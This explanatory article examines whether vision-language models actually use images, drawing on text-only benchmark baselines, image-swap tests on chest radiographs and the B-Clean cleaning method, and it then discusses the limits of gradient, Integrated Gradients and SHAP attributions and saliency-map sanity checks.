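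To test how much a benchmark's text reveals about the answers, the researchers trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the small model, which had trained on questions from the same benchmark. The result shows that the questions' wording contains enough information for a high score, but it provides little evidence about whether the other models or the radiologists used the X-rays.

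GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in this comparison when the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and told the model to guess. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image is present draws on hidden patterns it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. They did not examine the model's internals, so this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the explanation, developers who screen a benchmark by asking a model to guess will miss some questions that the model can answer without the image.

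### Cleaning a benchmark

The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images included. An optional step also removes questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the benchmark. When three models were compared without the optional step, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions on three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images.

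Models probably got many of the removed questions right by luck. If three models each choose at random among five options, at least one is right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to five models and found that it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from independent random guessing. The rule also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions that did not ask for a yes or no, which is better evidence that the text gives answers away, because blind guessing rarely succeeds on those questions.

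The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret on their own. A model that gave identical answers with and without images would score zero, because B-Clean would have removed every question it got right. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores only to compare models that were used in the cleaning. Even these comparisons can be fragile. Two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro after cleaning, but they were then only 1.1 percentage points apart on 428 questions, or about five answers.

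### Measuring dependence on the image

Ahmed and colleagues also define a measure of dependence that doesn't involve accuracy:

G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ]

Here p(· | Q, V) is the model's probability distribution over answers to question Q with image V, and V′ is another image drawn independently from those that could accompany the same question. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. G is zero exactly when the answer distribution does not change with the image, so it is a replacement test for the image. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for one X-ray and 60% for another, "yes" is the most likely answer for both, but the pair still contributes about 0.09 to G.

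The paper also proves how much ignoring the image raises a model's loss. The best model with G = 0 has a standard training loss exactly I(A; V | Q) higher than the best model overall, where I(A; V | Q) is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose a question asks whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the X-ray always reveals the answer. If half the X-rays show pneumonia, ignoring them raises the average loss per question by 0.69. If 99% do, the increase is only 0.06, so training only weakly favors using the image.

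Ahmed and colleagues report a simpler quantity, the gain in accuracy from adding the image, for the ten domains of their benchmark. Their five models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both newer than the models in the Mirage study. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Domain | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% | 77 |
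| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 34% | 88% | 54 |
| Chest radiographs (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| Pathology (PathVQA) | 28% | 46% | 18 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Educational videos (Video-MMMU) | 39% | 49% | 11 |
| University subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| Specialist medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 1 |

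The large gains show that the models use the image in those domains. The small gains are harder to interpret. A limit on reply length cut off long answers, which may explain the 10% on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 scored 76% in the Mirage study. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so its part of the average comes from the other 21%, which are unrepresentative. A gain near zero also doesn't mean that G is zero, since answers can change without changing accuracy.

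The same models declined to answer without the image most often in the domains where the image helped most. They declined 49% of the time for text in photographs and almost never for microscopy. But mirages remain common across models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models on a test that included blank and unrelated images. Ahmed and colleagues found rates of 45% to 88% in ten open models, although human checks suggest that their automated judge overcounts mirages. They cut the rates to between 3% and 18% by training the models to decline when the image is blank or wrong, but the models then refused more often to answer questions about valid images.

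### Looking for mirages inside the model

A mirage is easy to recognise when there is no image, but when there is one, an answer based on the text can look the same as an answer based on the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to distinguish them by probing the internal activations of two open models. They labelled a response as a mirage if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. They labelled it as genuine if the model said it needed the image when the image was missing. To stop their probes from learning which topics go with which label, they rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where the rephrasing changed the label.

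On three benchmarks, simple probes of the model's main activations predicted the label correctly 57% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the response text was correct 45% to 67% of the time. The researchers take the difference as evidence that the activations contain more than surface wording. They also hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and another in which it builds a false image internally.

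Other probes, trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image, did much better, reaching 97% in one case. But the label comes from comparing the same two runs, which makes this result less impressive. A more basic weakness of the label is that a model may give the same answer with and without an image either because it ignored the image or because it used the image and the image supported the same answer as the text.

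### Unnecessary or ignored

Partial-input baselines have the same weakness. Even if the question alone is enough for a correct answer, the model may still use the image. A doctor who hears about a fever and a productive cough can guess pneumonia before seeing the X-ray, but would still change her mind if the X-ray showed a broken rib and clear lungs.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this inference on RoBERTa, an older language model, which they trained on SNLI. A version that saw only part of the input scored 70%, and a version that saw all of it scored 91%. They then took examples that a simple model had labeled correctly, some of them predictable from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. In one example, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis, that she is riding the ox in a desert,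 contradicts it. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

A model that read only the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after the edit. The full model gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to implied. The researchers also edited 300 examples from a related task, on which accuracy was about 75%. They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might ignore the rest of the input, but does not prove that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and data sets and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

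The same reasoning applies to images. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), two models completed the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Given only the text, they assigned "moon" probabilities of 78% and 100%. Adding a picture that pointed to the sun instead lowered those probabilities to 17% and 0.02%, and "sun" became more likely than "moon". Both models therefore used the picture, although they could complete the sentence without it.

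An image that conflicts with the text is therefore a stronger test than a missing image. A model that ignores the image can behave just like one that uses it when the image and text support the same answer, but only a model that uses the image can follow it when they support different answers. Using a conflicting image also avoids an incomplete input, which the model may treat as a special case.

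Gu and colleagues ran such a test on leading models. In 40 medical questions, they replaced the image with one that supported a different option, which then became the correct answer. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on shallow associations between images and answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder.

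Their figures also show that GPT-5 uses the images. If it ignored them, the swap would not change its probabilities of giving the old answer and the new one. Those two probabilities add up to at most 100% for any question, so its accuracies before and after the swap could not add up to more than 100%, apart from chance variation. GPT-5's add up to 135%. GPT-4o's accuracies, 36.7% and 41.7%, add up to only 78%, so this argument doesn't show whether GPT-4o uses the images. On the larger benchmark from which the questions came, GPT-5 had kept 84% of its accuracy without any images. An auditor who ran only that test might have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 ignored them.

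### Swapping radiographs

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight open systems more thoroughly, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Two of the systems were text-only controls that received the question but no image. For questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers kept the wording fixed and replaced the radiograph with another patient's. One swap left the correct answer unchanged, and the other reversed it.

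They then counted how many initially correct answers changed. A perfect system would change none of them in the same-answer swap and all of them in the opposite-answer swap. The difference between the two rates is zero for a system that always gives the same answer, and close to zero for one whose answers change regardless of the finding. The table compares the five systems that received both image and question with the better text-only control.

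| System | Accuracy | Answers changed, same-answer swap | Answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question, whatever the image. Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma clearly used the radiograph, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped in a radiograph that contradicted those answers. The swapped images could also differ in other ways, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken. When the researchers compared only images with the same view, the models stayed in the same categories.

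For 452 of the questions, every finding was present, so a system that always said yes would score 100%. The text-only control scored 91.8% on these without seeing any images, which was higher than Gemma's score. The swaps prove that Gemma uses images, and on these questions using them lowered its score.

Qwen changed 48% of its correct answers in the opposite-answer swap, but it kept 64% of them with no radiograph, a result that on its own might suggest it mostly ignored images. When the researchers substituted random noise or a photograph of a cat, Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma gave only "no" answers to questions about whether a finding was present. Such results show a model's default answer without a radiograph, but not how it reaches its answer when it has one.

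Mistral's output does depend on the image, since a new radiograph often changed its answer, but the changes were almost unrelated to the finding in question. An auditor who measured only how often the output changed would have passed it. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found a similar pattern in 13 models that judged whether phrases were literal or figurative, with instructions to ignore any picture. A picture of the correct sense changed 20.5% of their labels, and a picture of the wrong sense changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction the pictures suggested. A swap test should therefore check whether answers change in the right direction, as well as whether they change.

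An answer can also stay the same when it should change. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object a question asked about with a different one, so the right answer became no. Six open models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. According to the paper, a model can keep its answer even when its internal support for that answer has weakened considerably.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether the systems used the right part of the radiograph, by blacking out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 9.6% when they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, in most cases the mirror image of the marked region. For Qwen the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%, which means much of the effect came from the black rectangle itself. Gemma kept most of its correct answers with the marked region hidden. Some radiographs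 had several marked regions and the rectangle covered only one, so the finding was still visible elsewhere, but Gemma also kept 62% of its correct answers on radiographs with a single marked region.

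## What attribution scores can and cannot show about dependence

Blacking out part of a radiograph tests only the part the auditor chose, whereas attribution methods score every feature of an input at once. Under three widely used methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP), a feature can score zero even when the output depends on it, though people often read a zero as proof that it does not.

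### How the three methods work

The gradient of the output with respect to feature j, written ∂f/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradients are 3 and 1. A gradient is useful only if the output varies smoothly. Model C's yes-or-no decision changes only at its threshold, where income exceeds debt by 20, so its gradients are zero for almost every applicant. An auditor would need the gradient of an underlying score instead.

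Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient of feature j along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

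SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapts the Shapley value. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep the values of the input and the rest take values from a baseline distribution, often the training data. With no feature fixed, v is the average output, and with all of them fixed it is f(x). The SHAP score of feature j is the change in v when j joins the fixed features, averaged over all the orders in which the d features could join:

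φⱼ(x) = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j.

Model C refuses the applicant with income 50 and debt 35. If a refusal counts as 0 and an approval as 1, the average output is 0.6 over a uniform baseline of incomes from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 40. Fixing income at 50 raises the average to 0.75, and then fixing debt at 35 lowers it to 0. In the other order, fixing debt lowers it to 0.45, and then fixing income lowers it to 0. SHAP averages each input's contributions over the two orders. Income's are +0.15 and −0.45, which average −0.15, and debt's are −0.75 and −0.15, which average −0.45. SHAP therefore attributes three times as much of the refusal to debt as to income.

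### Completeness and linearity

There are no known correct attribution scores to check a method against. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is only one prediction but an unknown score for every feature, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Researchers therefore choose methods by the rules, or axioms, that the scores obey.

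A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)].

In the example above, −0.15 − 0.45 = 0 − 0.6. Linearity usually means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a related definition. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), feature j must get the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. The gradient is linear but not complete.

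All three methods give a constant model scores of zero. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so Integrated Gradients averages zeros. Its v(S) is the same for every set S, so every difference in the SHAP formula is zero. But a model whose scores are all zero for one input may not be constant. If the method is complete, zero scores imply that f(x) equals the average output over the baseline, which the auditor could have checked without computing any scores.

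### Zero scores for features that matter

A feature can have a SHAP score of 0 at an input where the output is sensitive to it. For f(x) = x² with a baseline uniform on (−1, 1), the average of x² over the baseline is 1/3. Since x is the only feature, completeness requires its SHAP score to be x² − 1/3, which is 0 at x = 1/√3 (about 0.577). But the derivative there is 2x, or about 1.15, and raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.012.

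Gradients fail in the opposite case. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, because x moves a distance of 2 and the gradient averages 0.5 along the path (1 on the first half, 0 on the second). The zero gradient correctly shows that small changes have no effect at x = 2, but lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

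In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate three claims that people confuse in such cases: that a feature is irrelevant over all inputs, that it is irrelevant in some neighbourhood of one input, and that its gradient is zero at one point. For a smooth function, each claim implies the next, but not the reverse. The function of Sundararajan and colleagues satisfies the second and third claims at x = 2, but not the first. The function x² satisfies only the third at x = 0.

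With Integrated Gradients, a feature also gets zero whenever its value equals its baseline value, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the input scores zero, however much it affects the output. A feature that differs from its baseline can also get zero even though the output depends on it. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, although lowering x₂ below 1 would lower the output. The Shapley method gives them 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

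Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival risk.

### Averaging scores over many inputs

An auditor can avoid some of these errors by computing scores for many inputs. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends treating the SHAP score as a function of the input and checking whether it varies. For x², the score is x² − 1/3, which is zero at only two points. In practice, many scientists average the absolute SHAP scores over their data and discard features with a low average.

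Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can fail when features depend on each other. In their example, the data lie on a ring, and a feature has a SHAP score of zero at every point of the ring although the output clearly varies with it. A smaller example works the same way. A model scores applicants on two features, P and Q, each with the value 1, 2 or 3:

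| | Q = 1 | Q = 2 | Q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | 2 | 2 | −14 |
| P = 2 | −1 | −1 | 7 |
| P = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data contain four applicants, with (P, Q) values of (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Their scores are 2, −1, −1 and 0. Among these applicants, P alone determines the score, and the first two have different scores although they differ only in P. Yet if the same four applicants form the baseline, SHAP gives P zero for all four and assigns the whole score to Q.

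For the first applicant, the average score starts at 0. If P is fixed first, the average falls to −2 because it now includes the −14. If Q is fixed first, the average stays at 0, and fixing P then raises it to 2. P's contributions of −2 and 2 cancel. No applicant has the combinations that score −14 and 7, but SHAP uses them because it draws the missing features independently of the fixed ones.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, which creates the missing combinations. In the example, P then gets −8 at (1, 3) and 4 at (2, 3). They prove that a feature's SHAP scores are zero on all such combinations exactly when the output does not depend on that feature for any of them. Zero scores therefore prove independence, but only if they are exact and computed for every combination.

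The paper also proves a result for scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the model has d features, its output lies between 0 and 1, and the average absolute score of one feature on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that ignores that feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than d²ε. With 10 features and ε at 0.001, the limit is 0.1. This guarantee is weak, because a function that always outputs 0.5 already has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25.

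### What a non-zero score proves

If a model ignores a feature everywhere, its gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores for that feature are zero under the formulas above. A non-zero score therefore proves that the output depends on the feature somewhere, unless the score is non-zero only because of estimation error. For the gradient, that dependence is at the input being explained. For Integrated Gradients, it may be anywhere on the straight line between the baseline and the input. For SHAP, it may be at any point that combines some of the input's feature values with baseline values for the rest.

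This doesn't hold for every version of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee originally defined v(S) by drawing the missing features from cases that match the fixed ones, and used independent draws as an approximation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that with matched draws, a feature the model never uses can get a non-zero score if it correlates with one the model does use.

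Model B approves northern applicants and refuses southern ones, so its output does not depend on income. Suppose half the applicants are northern, and 80% of northern applicants but only 20% of southern ones have a high income. For a northern applicant with a high income, matched draws still give income a SHAP score of 0.15, compared with 0.35 for postcode. Independent draws correctly give income a score of 0.

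Even with independent draws, the size of a feature's score does not reliably show whether the feature is relevant to a particular decision. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models in which the feature with the largest score is irrelevant to the prediction, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features sufficient for that prediction. The score includes the feature's effect on the output for other inputs.

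### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the attribution scores for one input can tell how small changes to that input would affect the model's output, for example whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's credit score.

They treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the credit score rises with income near the applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The auditor looks at the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, tossing a coin if she likes. Her specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the null hypothesis, that she correctly keeps it. Her sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the alternative, that she correctly rejects the null hypothesis. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

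specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

An auditor who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already meets this limit.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of neural networks of moderate size.

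The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. For example, here are four lenders whose credit scores depend only on income and vary linearly between the incomes shown. The applicant earns 50, and the baseline is an income of 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 40 | Score at 50 | Score at 60 | Attribution to income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
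| D | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | score rises |
| E | 0 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | score falls |
| F | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | none |
| G | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 | score rises |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the credit score at 50 minus the credit score at 0, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the values in the table. An auditor who sees an attribution of 50 cannot tell Model D from Model E. If she then rejects the null hypothesis with probability h, she is right about Model D with probability 1 − h and about Model E with probability h. Her specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and her sensitivity at most h, which gives the bound.

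The general proof follows the same steps. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any model behaviour near the input and any target attribution. Outside that region, they continue the model as a straight line and choose its slope so that the average output over the baseline equals the output at the input minus the target attribution. Linearity lets them do this one feature at a time. The construction works for every input and every target, including zero.

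The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution scores may still be useful for a typical trained model. It also covers only decisions based on the scores for a single input, so it is consistent with the result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which requires scores for many inputs. It does not apply if the whole baseline lies inside the neighbourhood or if the feature has only two possible values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP with matched draws, but their proof does not cover it.

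One result covers the average case. It concerns models of the form axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the task is to tell whether the output rises or falls at x = 1. If the baseline distribution is centred on 0 and its average nth power is between 1/2 and 1, the sign of any complete and linear attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time. These models are far simpler than a neural network.

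### Why the gradient can succeed

The gradient gives the correct local effect for each of the four lenders (1, −1, 0 and 1). It isn't complete, so the theorem does not apply, and it uses no baseline, so the model's behaviour far from the input cannot affect it. By definition, changing a feature by a small amount α changes the output by α times the gradient, plus an error that shrinks faster than α. For small enough changes, the gradient therefore shows whether the output is nearly flat or clearly sloped.

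How small the change must be depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues fix a model first and then pick a distance at which the gradient works. No single distance works for all smooth models, because a model can be flat at one point and rise steeply just beside it. To rely on a gradient for a change of a given size, an auditor needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

### How the methods did on trained networks

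Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether these methods do better on real networks than in the worst case. They used five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three image data sets (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). They trained ten networks on each data set from different random starts, and computed attributions for 20 test examples with each network.

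The test had two tasks. The first was to say whether raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it did. The second was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. The true answers for each feature came from 20 copies of the example in which the feature was moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

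| Method | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients | close to random guessing in almost all tests | close to random guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | sometimes much better than guessing, sometimes no better | close to random guessing |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for such copies. Both methods use only inputs close to the original, so they suit tasks about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were so simple that a gradient stayed accurate over a 10% change.

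In the image experiment, the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten pixels per image, although the software they used for SHAP blocks out groups of pixels. The experiment did not test whether an attribution map can find an important region, which is what people usually use one for.

### Simpler models

For some kinds of model, an auditor can work out from the scores how the output depends on the input. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model is linear, with weight wⱼ on feature j, and the features are independent, the SHAP score for feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). An applicant with the average income gets a score of zero for income, however large the weight on income. For anyone else, the auditor can find the weight by dividing the score by the difference between the applicant's income and the average.

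The same approach extends to additive models, which are sums of a separate function for each feature. A feature's SHAP score is the value of its function minus a constant, so plotting the scores for many inputs shows the function's shape. This fails when features interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values reveal little about how such models respond to changes in the data. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a score of 0.5, but a small change in x₂ has 100 times the effect of an equal change in x₁.

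Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when the output never changes faster than some fixed rate, so assuming such a limit isn't enough.

### Scoring groups of features

Some errors in attribution scores come from dividing a joint effect among single features. Suppose a model returns 1 if two features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the features get scores α₁ and α₂, and the scores of whichever features are present should add up to the model's output. With only one feature present, the output is 0, so the error is |α₁| or |α₂|. With both present, the output is 1, so the error is |1 − α₁ − α₂|. These three errors add up to at least 1 whatever the scores are. A single score of 1 for the pair, counted only when both features are present, has no error.

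*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) generalises this. For certain products and sums of products, it calculates that the smallest possible error of single-feature scores grows exponentially with the number of features. For a polynomial with m terms, scoring m groups of features is enough to remove the error. The paper then builds networks that choose groups of features, make a prediction from each group alone and output a weighted sum of the predictions. The explanation is accurate in one sense, because the output is that weighted sum.

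Grouping features does not establish which features the output depends on. The network chooses the groups and weights after processing the whole input, so a feature outside every group can change the output by changing that choice. Grouping also doesn't solve the problem in the impossibility theorem, because a correct score for removing a pair of features together doesn't show how a small change in one of them would affect the output.

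### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the whole output. Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum, though results with both were often close to guessing. They see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

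*VARSHAP* (2025) traces the problem to SHAP's dependence on distant inputs and proposes a more local score. The theorem's assumptions don't hold for a baseline close to the input, but the resulting scores describe the model only in a small region around that input.

An auditor can get a definite answer by choosing a baseline that differs from the input in only one feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP then assign every other feature a score of zero, and by completeness, the remaining score equals the change in output between the two inputs. This is a replacement test with one substitute, and the auditor could get the same result more simply by running the model on both inputs and comparing the outputs.

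The baseline also affects comparisons between methods. A common check replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the model's output for the class falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) applied it to more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier in *Back to the Baseline*, and the ranking changed with the values they substituted. They prove that the same happens in linear models. If the check sets features to zero, each removal changes the output by the weight times the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients is among the best methods. If it adds random noise instead, only the weight matters, and the plain gradient is among the best. No existing substitute they tested both removed the information in the image and kept the image realistic.

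Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An audit of dependence should report at least the baseline and how missing features were filled in, since either can turn a zero score into a non-zero one.

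### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to state the question precisely and evaluate the model at many nearby inputs. Suppose the output is 0 at the input, and the auditor wants to know whether it reaches at least ε anywhere as a feature rises by up to δ. She also knows that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. She draws n values at random from the range and reports dependence if any output is above zero. She never raises a false alarm, and according to the paper her probability of detecting a real effect is at least

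1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five queries give a 92% probability of detecting the effect. The formula assumes that the output is above zero on both sides of its peak. If the peak is at the edge of the range, the region where the output is above zero can be half as wide, and the auditor needs 11 queries to exceed 90%.

The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features may matter only in combination. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the tenth power. Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a 90% chance of detection. If the effect is confined to a corner of the range, the region to find is 1,024 times smaller, and the number rises to over 20 million. They also prove that no method that only queries the model can avoid this exponential growth in the worst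 case.

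## Whether an explanation reflects the model or only the input

An explanation is evidence about a model only if it could have been different for a different model. Attribution maps for images often come close to failing this condition, because they can resemble the input image regardless of what the model has learned.

An edge detector is the extreme case, because it marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model at all. Most edges in a photograph of a dog belong to the dog, so the result looks like a sensible explanation of why a classifier labeled the photograph "dog". It would look just as sensible for a model that gives the same output for every input, or for one that uses only a watermark in the corner. If the explanation E(x, f) of model f at input x is the same for every f, it depends only on x, and an auditor can learn nothing about the model from it.

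Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are all computed using the model, so their scores must depend on it at least partly. But much of what a person sees in the resulting map may still come from the image.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

The two standard tests of this come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018).

The first test randomises the model's weights. The researchers computed a map for an image with a trained network, then replaced the learned weights with random ones and computed the map again for the same image. In one version, they randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output layer, until no learned weights remained. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

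In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If explanations of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they would reveal nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

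Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two were rank correlations of the pixel scores, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third was SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth was the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the direction of edges in each part of a map.

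The table shows the results of the weight test. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at certain units during backpropagation. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps.

| Method | After randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | maps change | pass |
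| Guided BackProp, Guided GradCAM | maps hardly change | fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | signs change, visible shape remains | depends on the measure |

In one example, Guided BackProp gave virtually indistinguishable maps of a bone X-ray for a trained network and one with random weights. In the label test its maps changed, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant for a network that had only memorised random labels.

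The result in the last row is split because both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its distance from a baseline. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 1, 10 and 100, and the trained network's gradients are 2, −3, 1 and 2. The products are 0, −3, 10 and 200. With random gradients of −1, 2, −3 and 1, the products are 0, 2, −30 and 100. The absolute values rank the pixels in the same order both times, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is only 0.2. A viewer who looks at colour strength therefore sees the input image in both maps.

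### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task as well as on the explanation method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. Similar saliency maps for the two networks would then both be right, and their similarity wouldn't show that the method ignores the model.

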